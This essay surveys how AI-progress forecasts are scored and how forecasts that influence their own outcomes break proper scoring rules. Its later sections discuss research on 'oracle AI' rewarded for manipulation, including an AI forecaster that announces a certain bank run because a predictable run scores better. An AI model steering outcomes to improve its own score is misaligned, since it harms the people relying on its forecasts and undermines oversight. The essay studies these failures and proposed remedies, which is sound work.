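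Questions about AI progress tend to go the same way. A better method of training language models can raise scores in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity within months. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of r, the average over N questions is as noisy as an average over

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey would be worth about 4.4 independent questions. However many questions of this kind we added, they would never be worth more than five.

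Gambling can also be rewarded when questions are related. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics for 2025, when the presidential election is a coin toss. A forecaster who guesses the winner and bases every other answer on that guess has an even chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of finishing first than one who forecasts honestly.

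The same strategy works for AI. Suppose ten questions will all resolve yes if progress is fast and no if it is slow, and each case is equally likely. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% on every question scores 0.01 if progress is fast and 0.81 if it is slow. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. A leaderboard published after a fast year would have such gamblers at the top, alongside any forecasters who knew that the year would be fast.

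*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would help most if they ran for many years, because ten tournaments in different years would show whether a forecaster can tell years of fast AI progress from slow ones, which a single tournament with ten times as many questions mostly couldn't do.

### The trend as a reference forecast

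The obvious public reference forecast for an AI benchmark is an extrapolation of its past trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted in 2017 that political experts had predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But the gradings of the 2016 survey, the AI 2025 survey and *AI 2027* compared the forecasts with outcomes, with altered versions of themselves or with one another, and not with a simple trend fixed in advance. They therefore can't show what the forecasters added beyond extrapolation.

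The written explanations in the AI 2025 survey suggest that whether experts beat a trend formula would vary by question. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated Cybench partly because they didn't extend the existing trend, so a formula might have beaten them. On revenue, many respondents did extrapolate, at two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so someone who foresaw that would have improved a lot on the trend.

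Someone has to choose the trend before the outcome is known, or hindsight will again be a problem. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% within about a month, and a straight line through those two points would have passed 100% less than four months later. An S-shaped curve through the same points could level off at almost any score above 24%. Once the organizers have recorded a formula's forecasts, they can use them as we used market prices earlier, to test whether combining them with the experts' forecasts predicts better than the formula alone.

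### Questions decades away

None of this helps directly with a question that will resolve in 2060. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not lean toward higher or lower estimates. They may still be better at long-range questions, but their accuracy doesn't yet favor either side of the debate.

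Another approach is to grade people now, against something other than the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. The squared distance between the two serves as the loss:

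(forecast − other group's median)²

The idea is that a forecaster who expects the others to be careful and well informed can best predict their forecasts by working out the right answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider existential risk particularly hard for ordinary tournaments because feedback on accuracy is slow.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing may settle on an easy answer instead of a good one. Karger and Monrad's team illustrates this with three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modeling. Whichever of these answers they agree on, nobody gains by being the only one to change.

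If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious work, only 500 million is stable, because the others have to match that person's answer to win. This also assumes that careful people would reach the same answer, which is far from clear for pandemic deaths or the arrival of AGI.

In an experiment on questions that did resolve, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different grading methods. People graded on how well they predicted other forecasters were about as accurate as those graded on the outcomes with a proper rule, and both groups were more accurate than people who weren't graded. In a second study, superforecasters graded on predicting other forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Such questions never resolve, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

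Reciprocal scoring can motivate effort, but it can't correct a mistake that both groups share. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result that AI achieved in 2025. A forecast of 40% would have had a better Brier score (0.36) than a forecast of 2.3% (0.95). But scored against a group median of 2.3%, the 40% forecast would have had a loss of 0.14, and the 2.3% forecast would have had a perfect score of zero.

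### Grading against a proxy

Witkowski and colleagues proposed a more general method, called proxy scoring, in 2017. Instead of waiting for the outcome, it scores forecasts against an estimate of the probability, such as a carefully weighted average of many people's forecasts. If the forecast is p, the proxy is z, and the forecaster believes the probability is q, the loss is (p − z)². When the forecaster expects the proxy to equal q on average, the expected loss is

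(p − q)² + (variance of z)

The forecaster can't affect the variance, so honesty is the best strategy, just as under the Brier score.

A good proxy is also much less noisy than an outcome. For an event with a 50% chance, the outcome is always 0.5 away from the true probability. If a proxy is typically off by 0.1, the difference between two forecasters' scores will be a fifth as noisy, so telling them apart equally reliably will take one twenty-fifth as many questions. That would be very valuable for AI forecasting, where independent questions are scarce.

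The weakness is in the condition on the proxy. Suppose public evidence supports a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2040. An analyst has seen an unpublished result that raises the chance to 60%, and nobody else will see it before the grading. Here is what the analyst can expect:

| Report | Expected Brier score, graded on the outcome | Loss, graded against a consensus of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
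| 60% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0 |

A forecaster who hides the information scores 0.09 worse than one who reveals it if forecasts are scored against the outcome, and 0.09 better if they are scored against the consensus. Scoring against the consensus therefore discourages the forecast that would add the most to public knowledge.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But to move the median of 50 forecasts, whoever finds the evidence also has to persuade most of the team. That may be realistic for their example, an untranslated foreign-language article, but it is less realistic for an AI lab's unpublished results, which an employee may not be free to share.

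### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A third possibility is to grade today's forecasts against what experts think later. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to do this in its standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for questions that data can't settle (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The first three rounds, in 2025, included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy.

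Where possible, the organizers will use ordinary outcomes. They use the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates. For quantities, they usually ask for the values that a forecaster thinks have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. If g is the value given for probability τ, and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ(y − g) if y is above g

(1 − τ)(g − y) if y is below g

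For the 25% value, each point too high adds three times as much to the loss as each point too low. Raising the forecast g slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per point if the outcome is below g, and reduces it by τ per point if the outcome is above. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome below g is exactly τ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true estimate of that value.

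The first results resemble those of the 2022 tournament. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the post noted, and 33% meant solving five.

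A single long-range probability can't show how soon a forecaster expected something to happen. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous problems in mathematics. If this happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, whether the solution comes in the first year or in 2039. Scoring can distinguish forecasters who expected it early from those who expected it late only if they also gave probabilities for earlier dates.

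For questions without suitable data, panel members will give their best estimate of the answer on the resolution date, and the organizers will grade the old forecasts against those estimates. To encourage honest estimates, the organizers expect to use a method such as reciprocal scoring.

Some questions are about the panel's future opinion. In the first survey, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues originally described the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. After criticism, the institute reworded its report to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

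The difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of panelists will recognize it, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose it anyway. Under squared error, the best answer is the expected share:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 15% = 37.5%

This answer is higher than the expert's own probability of rapid progress, and many other combinations of beliefs would lead to it. The question can be scored, but the score partly reflects how well the expert predicts colleagues. Asking separately for the expert's own probability would reveal that belief, although nobody could score it objectively.

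Scoring forecasts against a panel's later estimate penalizes private knowledge less than scoring them against a consensus formed at the same time. If the analyst whose unpublished result raised the chance of a milestone from 30% to 60% knows that the result will become public before the panel makes its later estimate, the analyst should expect that estimate to average about 60%, and honesty is again the best strategy. If there is only a 50% chance that the result becomes public by then, the analyst can expect the best score from reporting 45%.

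However, this case may rarely arise among the panel's best-informed members. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists skip questions because they have inside information, so the scores won't reflect what those panelists know.

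## What happens when the forecast changes the outcome

A panelist with inside information may also be able to influence the outcome. For example, someone who works at an AI lab might know the lab's next release date and be able to change it. The proofs that scoring rules are proper don't cover this case. John McCarthy, who first stated the link between proper rules and concave curves, explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster can't influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

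### Three kinds of influence

Take the question "Will the lab release its next model by June?" A forecaster could influence the answer in three ways:

- The announcement could change what other people do. If a well-known forecaster says 90%, a rival may rush out its own model, and the lab may hurry to keep up.
- The forecaster could act on the outcome. The lab's head of research could postpone the release.
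- The forecaster could decide how the question resolves. If the question relies on the lab's own press releases, the press office could call a limited preview a release.

To tell these apart, suppose the forecast stays in a sealed envelope until the question resolves. Nobody can react to it, but the head of research can still postpone the release and the press office can still choose its words. Only influence through the announcement is performative prediction in the strict sense. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea to machine learning. Its opening example is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks the borrower is likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

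### Forecasts that stay correct after people hear them

Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after a forecaster announces p. Until now we have assumed that f(p) is the same for every p. This is right for most questions. For example, a forecast about a swimming record doesn't change how fast anyone swims. When f(p) does depend on p, the forecast is called performative. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after people react to it.

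The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (writing about election polls) replied that a correct public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions.

For a yes-or-no question, the graph of f(p) against p can't be below the diagonal, where f(p) = p, at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. For questions with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

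Even when a fixed point exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that the forecaster would have to know the whole function f, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

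Jumps are another problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counselors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the forecast can then cause a large change in the outcome. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still learn to be calibrated, however people react, by randomizing between forecasts. This resembles the strategy that Foster and Vohra used to show that an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated, and it has a similar weakness. In Perdomo's example,

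f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 50%, and p − 0.01 if p is higher

No forecast here is a fixed point. But if a forecaster switches at random between 50% and a number just above it, the event happens half the time, so the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 100%, or always 0%, would score 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time.

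### Why the best report is usually not the honest one

With a performative forecast, the expected Brier score is

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

This is the same split into inaccuracy and unpredictability as before, with f(p) in place of the fixed belief q. But the forecaster can now also reduce the unpredictability by pushing the true probability away from 50%. A reader of the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* pointed out that the forecaster gains points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

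Suppose a well-known analyst announces the chance that an AI startup will raise money this year, and a confident forecast attracts investors. Let

f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p

so that each extra ten points in the forecast add three points to the true probability. (This is a version of a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues.) The fixed point is 0.42/0.7 = 60%. The expected loss works out to 0.4p² − 0.54p + 0.42, which is lowest at p = 0.54/0.8 = 67.5%.

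If the analyst has more influence, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the fixed point is still 60%. But the expected loss is now 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises, so the analyst scores best by reporting 100%.

| f(p) | Forecast | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 + 0.3p | 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.42 + 0.3p | 67.5% (best report) | 62.25% | 0.003 | 0.235 | 0.238 |
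| 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 100% (best report) | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The temptation to exaggerate starts with the smallest departure from honesty. In the first case, moving from 60% to 61% adds 0.00005 to the inaccuracy term and takes about 0.0006 off the unpredictability term. For small changes, inaccuracy grows with the square of the change, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to it. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the condition for a best report between 0 and 1:

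p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

where f′ is the slope of f. The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if f is flat at that point or the best report happens to be exactly 50%.

The log score has the same problem, although it makes reporting certainty too risky. The best reports under the log score are about 67% and 82% in the two cases.

Forecasters may also score best by sounding less sure than they are. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers elections in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favorite's supporters at home. With one version of Chan's formula, f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − ½)², the fixed point is about 73%, but the report that scores best is about 68%. The lower forecast brings out more of the favorite's voters and raises the true chance of winning to 76%.

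### How large the errors can be

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked how general this problem is. They were interested in "oracle AI", a proposed kind of AI that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. If developers train an oracle with a proper scoring rule and people act on its answers, the rule may reward it for influencing them.

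They proved that every strictly proper rule has cases with a single fixed point where some other report has a better expected score. Such cases are also typical. If we draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0% and 100% has zero probability of also being a fixed point. The condition above shows why for the Brier score, because it requires f to be exactly flat at the fixed point or the fixed point to be exactly 50%.

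They also showed that, on a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier rule, the report with the best expected score differs from the true probability by at most half the steepest slope of f. With a slope of 0.3, for example, the error can't exceed 15 percentage points. It reaches that limit when f(p) = 0.55 + 0.3p. The fixed point is then about 79%, but the best report is 100%, which makes the true probability 85%.

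The error is small for forecasters with little influence. If raising a forecast from 0% to 100% would move the true probability linearly by only two points, the best report is at most one point from the true probability. An anonymous participant in a large tournament probably has less influence than that, but a widely read newspaper or an AI system with a billion users might have much more.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in some cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper rules that make the error as small as desired, but they make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Even when influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the slope.

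To estimate the typical size of errors, they generated 1,000 random linear functions for questions with five possible outcomes and found the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them. The straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.10 would correspond to an error of about seven percentage points. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this setting.

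These figures show that large errors aren't limited to carefully chosen examples. They don't measure how misleading real forecasts are, because the random functions weren't models of any real audience. Estimating f for a real question is hard because a forecaster usually makes one announcement at a time, and we never see what would have happened after a different one.

### A bank run

Influence can also create several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

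f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once readers had reacted to them. The table adds the two reports that do best among low and high forecasts under the Brier score.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterward | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.240 |
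| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Depositors would prefer the forecast of 10% to the forecast of 90%, but the two have the same expected Brier score. The AI gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 95% likely. It could do this without any wish to harm the bank, because a predictable run scores as well as an equally predictable period of calm, and in this example the run is easier to make predictable.

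Bank runs are self-fulfilling because depositors copy what they expect other depositors to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be crowded. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one.

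### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People make some forecasts in order to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to prevent it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a forecast of a disease's spread that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong in hindsight, largely because of those measures.

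Boeken and colleagues use a simplified Covid-19 example to show that when a forecast changes the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, officials impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Even a forecaster who knows all this can't get a Brier score better than 0.25. They get that score by forecasting 50%, which makes many cases certain.

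A similar example shows how scoring can discourage warnings. Suppose that criminals have a 70% chance of carrying out a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid if its operators do nothing, and a 10% chance if they tighten security. The operators will tighten security only if an analyst's forecast is above 60%.

| Analyst's forecast | Operators' response | True chance of an attack | Expected Brier score |
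| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Do nothing | 70% | 0.22 |
| 70% | Tighten security | 10% | 0.45 |

The analyst gets the best expected score by saying 60%, the highest forecast that won't cause anyone to act. Saying 70% makes an attack far less likely but earns a much worse score than answering 50% to every question. A rival who waits for the warning and then says 10% has an expected score of 0.09 and will look like the better forecaster.

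The analyst's 70% warning was accurate for the case where the operators did nothing. But if the question is only whether an attack will occur, nobody can grade the warning for that case once the operators have acted.

If the operators' effort increased gradually with the forecast instead, so that f(p) = 0.7 − 0.6p, there would be a fixed point at about 44%. That forecast would be correct, but it would leave a 44% chance of an attack, whereas falsely announcing 100% would reduce it to 10%. So the most accurate public forecast doesn't always do the most good, although a forecaster who regularly exaggerated would presumably lose the operators' trust.

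### Influence that looks like information

High resolution in a forecasting record shows that the forecaster knew something if the forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes, but performative forecasts may have high resolution only because people acted on them.

Suppose a famous commentator knows nothing about AI startups. For each one, the commentator flips a coin and announces either a 100% or a 0% chance that it will raise money this year. Investors partly follow the advice, so a startup given a forecast of p raises money with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Of the startups that the commentator favors, 80% raise money, compared with 20% of the others.

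The commentator's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Murphy's split gives a miscalibration of 0.04 and a resolution of 0.09. The mutual information between forecasts and outcomes is 0.193 nats, the same as for the well-calibrated forecaster E in the earlier comparison. Mutual information is the same whether the forecasts reflect the outcomes or cause them.

The regression test against a market price would also mislead if it used the price from just before each announcement. If the market priced every startup at 50%, the commentator's forecasts would appear to add 0.193 nats to the market. If traders then moved the prices to 80% and 20%, a comparison with the later prices would show no gain. Sealing a random half of the forecasts until the questions resolved would reveal the commentator's influence, because the sealed forecasts would come true only half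 the time.

Recalibration can also worsen a forecaster's expected score. The earlier analyst, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, forecasts 100% and finds that the event happens 80% of the time. If the analyst corrects the next such forecast to 80%, the true probability falls to 70%. Correcting the forecast to 70% lowers the true probability to 65%, and so on toward the fixed point of 60%. Each correction brings the forecast closer to the true probability, but the expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.20 to 0.22 to 0.23 and eventually to 0.24.

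Perdomo and colleagues study this process as retraining a predictive model on data its own predictions have produced. They prove that the process converges if the loss function is well-behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. The fixed point it reaches, which they call "performatively stable", generally doesn't have the lowest possible loss. A reader who hears the analyst say 100% and privately treats it as 80% avoids this problem, because the private correction doesn't change what investors hear. That reader would expect a score of 0.16.

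### AI developers as forecasters of their own work

People at AI companies can influence outcomes without announcing anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

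Suppose someone had asked in September whether Anthropic would begin pretraining this model by the end of the year. An outsider who had worked out the original schedule might have said 90%, and would get a Brier score of 0.81 if the delay holds. An Anthropic executive who had already decided on the delay could have said 1% and scored almost perfectly. The executive's score would reflect access to the decision, so it wouldn't be evidence of an ability to foresee technical progress.

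Resolving the question would also depend on Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". An outsider could therefore have learned of the delay before the essay appeared, but only because the company had disclosed it.

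Like Anthropic, OpenAI has changed its own schedule. Kahn (2026) mentions in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Developers also influence much larger outcomes than training dates. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's view that the size of AI's risks is "something we could change with our actions". If he is right, a developer's forecast of those risks is partly a statement about what the developer intends to do.

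Forecasters with power over an outcome have a different incentive from those with power over an audience, because they can improve their expected score by making the outcome more certain. Suppose a lab's head of research thinks a release by June has a 60% chance, and can raise or lower that by ten points by reassigning staff. Under the Brier score, the best plan is to announce 70% and reassign staff to raise the chance to 70%, which cuts the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.21. If the chance had been 40%, the best plan would be to announce 30% and take staff away from the project.

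Either way the forecast is honest, because the head of research can change the actual probability of a release instead of misstating it. Over many such questions the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so nobody could tell from the record that the forecaster had been making likely releases more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

A lab is unlikely to rearrange its work to win a forecasting tournament, but it might do so to meet dates its managers announced if their bonuses or reputations depend on them. A public target date can also affect the outcome by giving staff a deadline or prompting competitors to speed up. If the lab meets the date, the result may reflect good foresight, extra effort or both.

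### When the developer decides the answer

The AI 2025 survey asked how OpenAI would rate the risks of its own models, which shows how a developer can control the way a question resolves. Respondents had to predict both what the models would be able to do and what OpenAI would say about it. According to Epoch AI, some respondents expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report higher risks, which may have made their forecasts too low.

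The definitions also left room for judgment. For biological and similar threats, a model could reach the "high" level by giving "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with only basic training in a relevant field. Careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model had done that, but only OpenAI's rating counted for the survey.

The median respondent had given a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion, the category OpenAI dropped, would rise from medium to high. OpenAI probably did not have the survey in mind when it dropped the category. But a forecaster who could cancel questions at will could easily improve their record. Someone who says 40% on questions that really have a 40% chance of resolving yes expects a Brier score of 0.24. If they could cancel every question that was about to resolve yes, only questions that resolve no would remain, and their score would be 0.16. If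 they had also said 0% throughout, their score would be zero, the best possible.

Prediction markets can add a financial motive to change the outcome. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a lab releases its model by June costs 90 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 10 cents. An employee who knows that the release will be late could turn $1,000 into $10,000 by buying "no", and the purchase would push the price toward the truth. An employee who could delay the release could make the same profit by buying "no" and then causing the delay, and the market's records would show the same trade.

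## Scoring forecasters who can influence the outcome

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep forecasters honest when their forecasts affect what happens. Most deal with influence that comes from announcing the forecast. They help less with someone like the employee who can delay a release, because the employee can change the outcome without announcing anything.

### Reshaping the scoring rule

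The analyst who forecasts whether a startup will raise money gains by exaggerating. How far it pays to exaggerate depends on the shape of the rule's dome H, the curve of expected losses from honest reporting. For any smooth proper rule, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · H′(p)/H″(p)

where f(p) is the true probability after the announcement. The left side is the forecaster's error. It is small if the dome bends sharply compared with its slope. For the Brier score the ratio H′/H″ is p − ½, which is large near 0 and 1.

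Oesterheld and colleagues solve this for yes-or-no questions with an exponential curve. If H(p) = −e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is f′(p)/K. If the slope of f is never above 0.3, setting K to 30 keeps the error within one percentage point. In the startup example, where f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, this lowers the best report from 67.5% to 61.4%, which makes the true probability 60.4%.

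The drawback is that accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With K at 30, the same small error lowers the forecaster's expected score about 150 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. The loss at 90% is about 26 billion times the loss at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee is exponentially uneven. A human expert might win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and an AI system trained on such a rule might never learn to forecast events whose probability is near 50%.

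The scoring rule also affects which fixed point the forecaster chooses. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. With a large enough K, the exponential rule gives the best score to a forecast near 90%, and its mirror image gives the best score to one near 10%. So whoever picks the rule has to know which outcome is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A rough argument uses the three-outcome case, where the possible forecasts form a triangle and the honest loss forms a dome above it. Contour lines on the triangle join forecasts with the same honest loss. The forecaster's influence might run in any direction, so keeping the error small would require the dome to bend sharply along the contours as well as across them. Each contour would then have to curve so tightly that it fit inside a tiny circle, but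 tiny nested loops can't fill a triangle.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability altogether. The expected Brier score is (p − f(p))² plus f(p)(1 − f(p)), and we would like to charge the forecaster only for the first term. They show that an unbiased estimate of such a term is enough. If the same forecast applies to two independent events with outcomes y₁ and y₂, one estimate is

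(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

which averages (p − f(p))². Every fixed point then has an expected score of zero, and every other report does worse. This could work for an analyst who announces one probability for a whole group of similar startups. It can't work for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

### Audits

Chan considers an expert who may face an investigation, as when lawyers subpoena a financial institution's documents. The expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability the event had before anyone heard the forecast. Suppose the penalty is c times the squared distance, and we add it to the Brier score. In the startup example, where the original probability is 60%, Chan's formula gives these best reports:

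| Audit penalty c | Best report |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 62.1% |
| 5 | 60.6% |

Larger penalties bring the forecast closer to 60% but never all the way. Chan proved that in both models of influence studied, no penalty makes the forecaster fully honest under any strictly proper rule, unless the original probability is 50% or the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The audit penalty for a tiny exaggeration, like the Brier score's penalty for inaccuracy, is too small to cancel the gain.

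Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat fee instead of rewarding accuracy. The expert can then affect only the audit penalty, and minimizes it by reporting the original probability.

This assumes that the auditor can tell how far the forecast was from the true probability, but an auditor who knew that probability wouldn't need the expert. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A more realistic auditor would compare the forecast with the expert's private notes. That would test the expert's honesty but give the expert no reason to learn more.

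The original probability may also be the wrong target. In Chan's election example, the favorite starts with an 80% chance, and a flat fee with an audit leads the expert to announce 80%. The announcement lowers the true chance to 69%, so the forecast is less accurate than the fixed point of about 73% would have been.

### Training that ignores influence

Developers can choose a training method that doesn't reward an AI system for its influence. One is the repeated retraining described earlier, in which each new forecast equals the true probability that the previous one produced. If this process converges, it reaches a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other methods also lead to or near fixed points, including gradient descent that ignores the system's own influence. A prediction market also ends up at or near a fixed point if each trader is small, because no trader gains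 much by moving the outcome.

These methods end up at a fixed point, but they don't choose it for its score. In the bank-run example, a system that starts by forecasting 59% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% will drift up to 90%. The starting forecast, which may be an accident of training, therefore determines whether depositors hear that the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

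Avoiding the incentive in training may not be enough. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a system trained only on historical data may still manipulate outcomes once it is in use and knows it can. Selecting among systems can also bring the incentive back. Suppose a developer trains several copies to forecast bank runs and keeps the one with the best Brier score. A copy that announces a certain run has a better expected score than copies at the fixed points, so the developer will tend to keep the manipulative one.

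Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is concerned that a capable system could use the choice among fixed points to pursue goals of its own. The proposed remedy is to report a set of probabilities instead of one. If f(C) is the probability that results when readers act on the set C, the system reports the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The system answers with a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set readers adopt, the resulting probability is also in the set, and every probability in the set can arise this way. The calculation starts with the probability if the system gave no answer, then repeatedly updates it to account for how people would react to the forecast. Under a mild assumption about those reactions, the set is the interval from the starting probability to the fixed point, where updating no longer changes the forecast.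 For example, if startups had a 50% chance of raising money with no forecast, and updating moved this to 57%, then 59%, and eventually 60%, the system would answer "50% to 60%".

Heitzig proved that such a smallest set always exists, so the system has no choice about what to report. But the set may leave out fixed points that repeated updating wouldn't reach, unless the system uses a variant designed to include them. Proper scoring rules are also hard to apply to sets, so the proposal specifies what a system should report but gives it no incentive to report it.

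### Forecasts for each possible decision

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. In the earlier power-grid example, an analyst could say that an attack has a 70% chance if the operators do nothing and a 10% chance if they tighten security. Both statements stay correct whatever the operators decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, which in this example is the operators' response.

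The conditions therefore have to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant for lunch. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a particular restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, so the forecast can still affect the meal after the restaurant is chosen.

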